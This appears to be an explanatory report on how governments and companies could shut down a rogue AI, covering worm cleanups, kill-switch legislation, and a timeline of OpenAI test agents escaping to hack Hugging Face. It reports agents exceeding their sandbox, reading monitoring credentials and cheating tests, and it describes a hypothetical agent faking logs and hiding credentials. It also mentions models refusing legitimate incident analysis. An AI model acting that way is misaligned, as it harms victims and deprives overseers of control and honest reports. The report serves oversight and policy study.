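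A single detonation also produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between detonations for the atmosphere to recover. The detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. If the AI then restored itself from backups, people would have destroyed the communications and computers they needed to fight it. Only a real detonation could settle the doubts about the pulse's effectiveness.

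An internet shutdown is less destructive, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considered three places to interrupt it:

- Routing: networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of these carriers are outside the United States, however, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once.
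- Domain names: twelve organisations run the 13 root servers that underpin website names, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. If all of them stopped, stored copies would keep most names working for about a day. Names mainly help people, and a capable AI might do without them.
- Physical connections: there are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would carry the rest.

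A partial internet shutdown might still be useful because slower copying gives defenders more time. A 500-gigabyte AI model can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 40 seconds, but at 100 megabits per second it needs about 11 hours. The shutdown would not remove copies already in place, though, and people would have to find them without using the internet.

The third measure is to release specialised AI against the rogue. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, modify themselves as they spread and use up the computing power the rogue needs, and a "hunter/killer" that would find the rogue and delete it. He rates these as more promising than the other two measures, but they are speculative. A hunter/killer that people can still control may be too constrained to win, and giving it enough freedom to win might create a second rogue. Its makers could, however,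 give it whole data centres, while the rogue had to find computing power where it could. Gruetzemacher would use such tools to neutralise the rogue after authorities had cut off its infrastructure, because the tools can't cut it off quickly themselves.

Vermeer's findings are bleak, but they apply to a country acting alone against an AI that has already spread around the world. He did not assess local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks would probably work better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. He also concludes that planning with other countries in advance could give governments options they would not have if they responded suddenly and alone.

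### A worm that defenders contained but never removed

Nobody has yet had to clear a rogue AI from the world's computers, but security teams have tried to clear simpler programs. One was Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had released a fix a few weeks earlier, but about 30% of Windows machines still lacked it in January 2009.

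Every day, each computer infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 internet addresses for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of them, so the defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, other companies and academic researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to coordinate the blocking. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, the worm's author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the defenders had less than three weeks to organise the blocking with more than 100 countries. They made a few mistakes, and the worm's author managed to update nearly a million machines, but the group largely prevented the author from controlling the network.

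Cleaning the computers went much worse. "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died," said the working group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared the cleanup of the Conficker worm in 62 countries. Defenders owned domain names that infected machines kept trying to contact, and the paper used almost six years of their servers' records of these attempts. It counted IP addresses hour by hour because some internet providers give customers a new address every day, so a longer count would have included the same machine several times.

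Six years after the fix, nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, or by half about every 18 months. At that rate, the remaining million would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there, possibly because internet providers did not think a worm that no one controlled was worth the expense. Some industrial networks still contain worms more than ten years old. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes computers too old for modern security software and too essential to take out of service.

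Mozi, a more recent worm that infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, does not seem to be dying out. In late 2023 somebody, either its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that removed it from infected devices. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, close to what earlier studies had found in 2019 and 2022. The devices keep infecting one another through old flaws that their owners have never fixed.

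Society can tolerate leftover computer worms because they can do little without instructions from their operators. An escaped AI agent would not need instructions, so one surviving copy could start again. But a worm is small enough to sit unnoticed on a forgotten office computer, while the most capable AI models need a lot of specialised hardware to run at a useful speed.

### Models that nobody can recall

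The developer of an open-weight AI model loses control of it as soon as people download it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor its use, revoke access, update its safeguards or discontinue it. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can also remove the safeguards, give the model tools and pass it on without the developer finding out.

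Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show why a model is harder to withdraw once people can download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosted, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. A website can stop offering the file, which makes it harder to get, but there is no reliable way to disable the copies people already have.

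Once a model is released, its safeguards would have to withstand users who want to remove them. Users can turn off a separate filter, and Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any safeguard built into the model itself. Before release, a developer can give a limited group access and watch for trouble, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Some experiments with filtering training data have greatly reduced what models know about biological weapons, though one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. Filtering seems less likely to prevent a loss of control, because the skills an AI would need to escape, such as programming and planning, are much the same ones that customers pay for.

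Downloading a model is much easier than running it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the largest open-weight models are mainly a risk in the hands of well-resourced groups, since few others can operate and modify them. Such groups often rent their hardware, in which case the cloud company can stop the model from running on its machines by refusing to serve them, even if the developer no longer can.

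Keeping a model closed may only delay public access to similar capabilities. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. If a developer withdraws a dangerous model, anyone may be able to download a similar one within a year.

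### When switching off works

An AI system is easiest to switch off while it runs only on machines that one cooperative company controls and its users can manage without it. GPT-4o met both conditions, and OpenAI still had an older version to replace it with. If the same system also ran a hospital's records and a port's cranes, the company could stop it just as quickly, but the hospital and the port would need another way to operate.

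Escaped copies make an AI system harder to switch off, but not impossible. A copied model is a file, and it does nothing until it runs on enough computing power. If it needs racks of specialised chips, authorities who know where those chips are can stop the copies without finding the files. This would be easier if the chips needed regular authorisation, and harder if some were in a country that refused to help. If the model can run on ordinary home computers, authorities have to find the copies themselves, and experience with the Conficker worm suggests they would miss a great many. Developers keep getting the same ability from less hardware, so controlling large data centres will probably become less effective against models of any given ability.

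Speed matters because an AI that is easy to switch off can become hard to switch off within hours. Once its copies are running on computers with many different owners, catching the ones that narrow measures miss requires broader measures that harm more bystanders. If the AI can also defend its power supply, or repair its machines without human help, people may no longer be able to cut off what it needs to run.

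Authorities would also need a way to tell whether the shutdown had worked. A lack of activity would not prove that the AI was gone, because it might only be waiting. Engineers would have to inspect or replace the machines before reconnecting them, and a country whose food deliveries depend on those machines might not be able to wait.

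## Who could order a shutdown, and would the order work?

Even when people can reach the machines running a dangerous AI system, someone with the authority to make others obey has to decide to stop it. Some people doubt that institutions would manage this in time, and the law in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, gives them good reason to.

### What American officials could do today

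Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI system. They considered a case in which the government concluded tomorrow that the system had escaped its operator's control and that only cutting its power would stop it. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, or for a computing facility where autonomous activity could harm people thousands of miles away.

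The US government has emergency powers over electricity, but Congress designed them to keep power flowing. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary respond to a shortage by ordering companies to generate, deliver or connect power. The Energy Department issued several emergency orders in the summer of 2026, and Spotlight PA (2026) reported six authorisations since May for two grid operators that together work across 30 states. The orders let the operators make data centres switch to their own backup generators to reduce demand, though neither operator had yet needed to. Such an order would not stop a rogue AI, because the data centre's computers would keep running on backup power.

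Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that nobody knows about |
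| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
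| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Officials would try to cut the power only if every earlier measure had failed. The developer might be unwilling to act or unable to, the AI might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that control is gone. Colgan and colleagues point out that these four failures are related when the AI is an adversary. A capable system could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. All four could therefore coincide more often than the once in 10,000 cases expected if they were unrelated and each had a one-in-ten chance.

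The example involves an agent far short of superintelligence. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity at a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space for computing. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. The firm notices nothing because the agent is feeding it false logs.

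The developer cannot stop the agent, because its licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the retrained agent or the servers. The firm could stop the agent if it believed there was a problem, but it sees none in its own records. The data centre's operator is the only other company that could, but it sees the firm as a tenant that pays its bills. If the companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

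Federal judges sometimes issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and they can do so without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Courts can also have machines removed. In March 2011 Microsoft and US Marshals, acting on a court order, seized servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. The servers were directing Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. But Microsoft had investigated for months and had sued about five weeks before the seizure, and Rustock could not decide on its own to move to other servers. In the leased-server case, investigators would first have to trace hundreds of break-ins to one tenant in one building. The agent might copy itself elsewhere before they had any evidence to show a judge.

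Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. The first difficulty is finding the agent. Running a model for users takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. In their RAND study of emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues recommended that governments track computing resources. That would help, but a register of data centres would not show which tenant was running which agent.

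Another problem is that backup power can keep data centres running without the grid, as it did in two recent events that severed their grid connections. It can also switch on very quickly. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to move to backup power at almost the same moment, and the grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand. A utility that cuts off a data centre may therefore achieve nothing until the diesel runs out, unless somebody inside stops the generators. But an operator willing to do that could just turn off the servers, so the power cut adds little when the operator cooperates. Because it may also not be enough to stop an operator who refuses, Colgan and colleagues call it at best a weak backstop.

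There are also legal and institutional uncertainties. A utility manager who receives an unprecedented request to disconnect a paying customer would want to know who has the authority to make it and who will pay if it is a mistake.

The Brown finding covers only domestic powers and a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. So the gap in the law matters most for incidents bad enough to justify a shutdown but not bad enough for officials to break the law. The gap is still serious, because an incident that gets steadily worse will probably pass through this stage first, when it is easiest to stop.

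### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill within a day of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging the Hugging Face break-in, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the government order the developers to use it, according to the announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

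The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The act would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary could order anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown, as long as the measure was proportionate to the incident.

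The trigger is a "covered incident", which includes unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes behaviour that need not hurt anyone, such as interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability or an action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. The secretary could therefore act before any damage occurs. Gruetzemacher's rule would not allow this, because it matches the response to the damage already done.

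But the trigger is also very loose. A coding agent that turns off a safety check without permission to finish its task would seem to qualify, and agents do things like this fairly often. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill settles who decides but does much less to settle when, because almost everything depends on what the secretary considers proportionate. It therefore does not really supply the clear threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing. The bill could be improved by borrowing from the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which proposes five warning levels for policymakers. If stronger orders required higher levels, companies would at least know in advance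 what to expect.

Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill would reverse the position that Colgan and colleagues describe, in which officials must persuade a judge before anything stops.

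The company would have to tell its users about the order as far as practicable, confirm that it had complied, and preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and activity records. Officials would check compliance through audits, system data or site visits. Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators need to know what went wrong, but the dangerous model would still exist and somebody would have to guard it.

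Ignoring an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, that is more than fourteen times its daily revenue from the system. But a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find the fine cheaper than stopping. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would bring the matter back to court. According to DW, the act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

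Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would stop it. This bill requires a working shutdown capability and has officials check that companies used it, so the criticism is a little unfair here. But the capability covers only what the developer, or another large company selling access, can control. In the leased-server example, the mid-sized firm probably earns too little for the bill to apply. The developer earns enough but has no access to the agent. The bill gives the secretary no power to order the data centre's operator or the local utility to do anything.

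It might not have covered the incident that inspired it, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes three cases in which Anthropic's models were also in tests and an outside vendor had mistakenly given them internet access. Government lawyers could argue that red-teaming requires a controlled environment and that an agent loose on the internet is no longer in one, and they might well win. But OpenAI's models were loose for four days, and a dispute over the definition during that time could have delayed a shutdown.

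The revenue test causes a similar problem. Read literally, it covers companies that earned $500 million from the system in question, and an unreleased model has earned nothing. Homeland Security could fix part of this problem, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses when doing so.

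Congress has shown interest in these powers but has been slow to grant them. In August, Ted Lieu said the bill needed to pass this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. In September, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to advance a separate AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the failure does not show that most senators opposed the bill.

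The other federal efforts from the summer of 2026 would mainly help officials spot problems early. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for developers of the most advanced models. In June the Trump administration ordered agencies to create a framework for reviewing such models before release. The White House said the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, but had not published the text five days later, when Lieu's office posted its overview. Several large companies had also agreed to show the government new models before release. DW notes that this commitment is voluntary and would not stop a model that was still in testing.

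### Could attackers use the switch?

Critics of the bill think it would make matters worse. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the scenario behind it, in which an AI disables air traffic control and locks its operators out of their own servers, as science fiction. A more practical objection is that a shutdown mechanism gives attackers a new target. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one model, anyone who can trigger its shutdown can disrupt them all at once. A hostile government might steal the credentials, forge an order or stage an incident that frightens officials into giving a real one. A rogue AI could try the same methods against the systems defenders were using to hunt it.

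When a government requires special access to a system for good reasons, a foreign intelligence service may use that access too, as happened with American telephones. A 1994 law requires phone companies to build their networks so that the police can wiretap them with a court's permission. In 2024, investigators found that hackers working for China had broken into some of the systems the companies used for those wiretaps.

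Supporters of a kill switch can reply that the switch mostly exists already. Any company that hosts a model on its own servers can turn it off, and an attacker with the right administrator access could do so today. The House bill would add a legal duty to maintain that ability. Officials would not shut a model down themselves but would send an order to the company, whose staff could call back to check that it was genuine. The bill also directs officials to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model down or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. An attacker would gain little from a false alarm that slowed a model for an hour before the company restarted it.

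These replies are much weaker when a signal can trigger a shutdown without a person's approval. Axios reported that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a system could react faster than any official, but anyone who fooled its detector could turn off the service. Similarly, a thief with the right key might be able to stop a great many chips that need regular authorisation. The objection therefore has little force against the House bill but considerable force against automatic switches, which are also the most likely to act in time against a fast-moving AI.

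### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already has a power that resembles a shutdown order. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can test a model, require the company to reduce a risk if the test raises serious concern, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but bringing a case does not automatically suspend them.

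However, the Commission controls only access to the European market, so a company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep running it in Virginia. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which leaves much the same gap as the House bill. The first dispute may be about this exemption. Stanciuc reported that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and that formal investigations were looming. An investigation could establish whether the exemption applies, but only long after the agents have stopped.

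Britain's broadest power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to energy, money, communications or health services. The regulations can permit officials to confiscate or destroy property, so they could presumably cover a data centre. The act also covers emergencies that are about to occur. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that relying on existing law would risk serious delay, and the regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. No government has used these powers, even during Covid-19, when ministers asked Parliament for a new law instead. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, contained a narrower power to give directions to regulated companies, including large data centres,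 when national security is at risk.

China's government included AI safety in the national emergency plan it revised in 2025. Two state-owned companies run nearly all of the country's grid, so a senior official could probably have a data centre disconnected without going to court first. It might take longer for that official to learn that a shutdown was needed. In the first weeks of Covid-19, the police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease, and local officials had their own reasons not to pass on bad news. A Chinese engineer who suspected that a favoured company's model was out of control could face the same pressures.

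| Power | Who decides | Trigger | How a company can fight it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US court order | A judge | Immediate and irreparable harm, for an order without a hearing | Ask the court to lift the order | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident, outside testing | Petition the secretary, then the appeals court; the petition does not pause the order | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
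| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about a systemic risk | Go to the EU's courts | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Civil Contingencies Act | British ministers | An emergency that has happened or is about to | Go to court; Parliament must also approve | In force, never used |

All four powers depend on somebody outside the company learning of the problem. Only the British one clearly covers an AI that is still in testing, runs on someone else's servers and has not yet harmed anyone.

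### Experts had low expectations of Washington

Early in 2025, RAND asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy which laws and policies might reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The experts assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds using the Delphi method, which lets participants revise their judgements after seeing how the group answered.

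The experts had little confidence in any of these categories. They rated most as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility by the end. The most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

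This partly supports the view that institutions are weak. Only twenty-four people answered, and they did so more than a year before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. They were also judging ways to make developers more careful, not an emergency power to stop a system that is already out of control. Someone could reasonably oppose mandatory audits and still want a minister to have that power. Their political forecast has held up so far. By August 2026 Congress was considering several bills, with sponsors from both parties, but none had yet made the companies accountable in practice.

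Much of the preparation needs no new law. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear procedures for escalating an alarm, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They wanted governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one. They also called for secure channels through which employees could report dangers, with protection for those who did, and suggested that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. These steps address two ways the early responses on the Brown ladder can fail: nobody is watching, or people cannot agree that control is gone. They would do nothing about a developer that knows what is happening and does not want to stop.

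### Why California could stop driverless cars

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Driverless cars need a permit to carry the public in California, and the regulator can limit or withdraw it, so the state did not need a new law or a judge's permission.

California had used that power in a more serious case three years earlier. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two days later the company stopped its driverless cars nationwide, including in places where California had no authority.

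A permit requirement shifts the burden of proof from officials to the operator. Without one, as in the leased-server example, officials must convince a court that the agent is dangerous while it continues to operate. Cruise needed a permit in San Francisco, so it had to convince the department that its cars were safe before they could carry passengers again. The Cruise case makes it hard to accept the RAND panel's low opinion of mandatory rules as a general judgment of what regulators can do.

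Even so, the suspension took 22 days. The department said this was partly because Cruise did not at first show officials the video of the car dragging the woman, which Cruise disputed. Even a regulator with strong powers can be slow if the company controls the evidence, and an AI that falsifies its own logs would make this worse. Cruise's cars were also easy to stop. The company knew where each one was, none of them could copy itself to another city, and passengers could take a taxi instead. A regulator could not stop an escaped AI agent on stolen servers by withdrawing its permit, because it would not have one.

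A permit system could still help with AI systems that have not escaped. If data centres needed a licence to run the most capable models, and the licence required them to accept emergency disconnection, the operator in the leased-server case would know its duty before an order came. California began requiring permits for testing driverless cars in 2014, when hardly anyone depended on them. A legislature that wanted permits for advanced AI would now have to impose them on products that many businesses already use.

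## Can institutions respond as fast as AI is deployed?

California began to require permits for driverless cars before anyone had seen how they would fail in traffic. Governments rarely act so early, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His explanation is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem cars caused. Parliament could still have shaped the industry then, but nobody could warn it about smog or about towns where it is hard to live without driving.

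Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised people who cannot foresee a technology's effects to prefer options whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank that proposed licensing chips, describes much the same dilemma for AI. AI changes faster than policy can be made, so most early rules will rest on projections. But waiting for full evidence would also fail, because safeguards take time to develop. The think tank wants the US government to write contingency plans for particular scenarios, so that officials can act quickly once the evidence arrives. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly officials can act and how much time they have.

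### A sum with a deadline

A response to a dangerous AI system comes in time if:

*detection + attribution + decision + execution < time until the system is out of reach*

The time institutions take to respond and the time until the system is out of reach are both measured from the moment the system goes wrong. Institutions first have to detect the problem, then attribute it by working out which system is responsible and who runs it. Somebody with authority then has to decide what to do, and others have to carry it out. The system is out of reach once the available measures can no longer stop it, for example because it has copied itself to machines that nobody can find.

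Because the left side is a sum, one slow step can make the whole response too slow, even if every other step is quick. A minister who can decide in ten minutes is not much help if nobody notices the problem for a week. The steps can overlap, though. A company that pauses a system before investigating removes attribution, and most of the decision, from the sum.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's 30-minute countdown to a pause starts only when the alert reaches staff. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, so it can take about an hour to get from the first sign to the pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

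Public institutions have much longer clocks:

| Clock | What starts it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal rule | A monitor picks up dangerous activity | About 1 hour to a pause |
| California, urgent cases | The developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours to a report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours to a report |
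| California's SB 53, ordinary cases | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days to a report |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission proposes the law | 5 years and 3 months to enforcement powers over general-purpose models |

The state deadlines start only when the company knows about the incident, so they leave out detection, which may be the longest step. They also require only a report, not a shutdown. A government that relied on these reports for its first warning could lose three days in New York or fifteen in California before its officials began deciding how to respond. California also counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but an agent that escaped without hurting anyone might fall under neither provision.

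The EU's five years are a different kind of delay, because legislators write laws before an emergency, which shortens the decision step when one comes. The history of the AI Act still shows Collingridge's problem. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission didn't gain its enforcement powers over those models until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

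### Seventeen days in July

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far of a response to agents that left their limits. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. Agents that could not solve their tasks went looking for the answers on other companies' systems. Most of these dates come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

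| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service, tightens its controls and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
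| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
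| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It did this without knowing who the attacker was, so a victim can sometimes respond without first identifying the attacker. But stopping the agents at their source was up to OpenAI, which did not yet know that they were its own.

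On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for staff to watch everything. OpenAI took about a day after its own alert to identify its agents as the source, but it also needed a victim that had investigated and was willing to compare findings. Officials in RAND's crisis exercises also had trouble with attribution.

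Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took 17 days to stop the model. Eleven days passed before the alert, and attribution took one more. Shutting everything down took another five, even though OpenAI owned the model and did not need anyone's permission. The company found a leftover version as late as 29 July.

Seventeen days was too long for Hugging Face, which needed OpenAI to act by 11 July, three days after the agents reached the internet. OpenAI missed that date by more than a week. But OpenAI regained control of the model, because it was still running on computers that the company controlled. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents copied the model elsewhere. If they had done so on 9 July, the same response would have come ten days too late to prevent it.

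Staff had seen warning signs long before this, so detection was not the main problem these figures make it seem. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the point when OpenAI began to stop the tests. Much of that delay occurred because people who had seen part of the problem did not treat it as an emergency. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that agents in separate tests had been communicating, or why that mattered. In fairness to the on-call staff, agents often cheat on tests, and stopping every run in which one did would halt a lot of harmless work.

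OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach deserves some caution. The company already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It then improved its monitoring using what it learned from its investigation, so the next incident may be harder to catch than a repeat of this one. Still, a day's warning is ample for a procedure that takes an hour. The change in the default may matter more than the faster warning. On 27 June the responders knew the activity was real and let the test continue, but under the new rule they would be expected to pause it.

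AI agents can also target the tools that monitor them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including sensor credentials from its security monitoring tool. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI does not describe them using those credentials to disable the tool. If an agent did disable it, detection could take months instead of days, and rules for responding to alerts would not help.

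Agreed warning levels might have made the early signals harder to dismiss, but the existing proposals don't fit the Hugging Face incident well. On the Institute for Security and Technology's five-level scale, level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, while level 4 includes measurable harm and cases where three or more signs appear together. The incident began in a test but caused damage at a real company, so officials could have argued for either level.

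Defenders can also use AI to respond faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to handle the attack code; their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Nobody can recall such a model if it proves dangerous, but being able to run it independently was useful in this emergency.

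### How fast the deadline is moving

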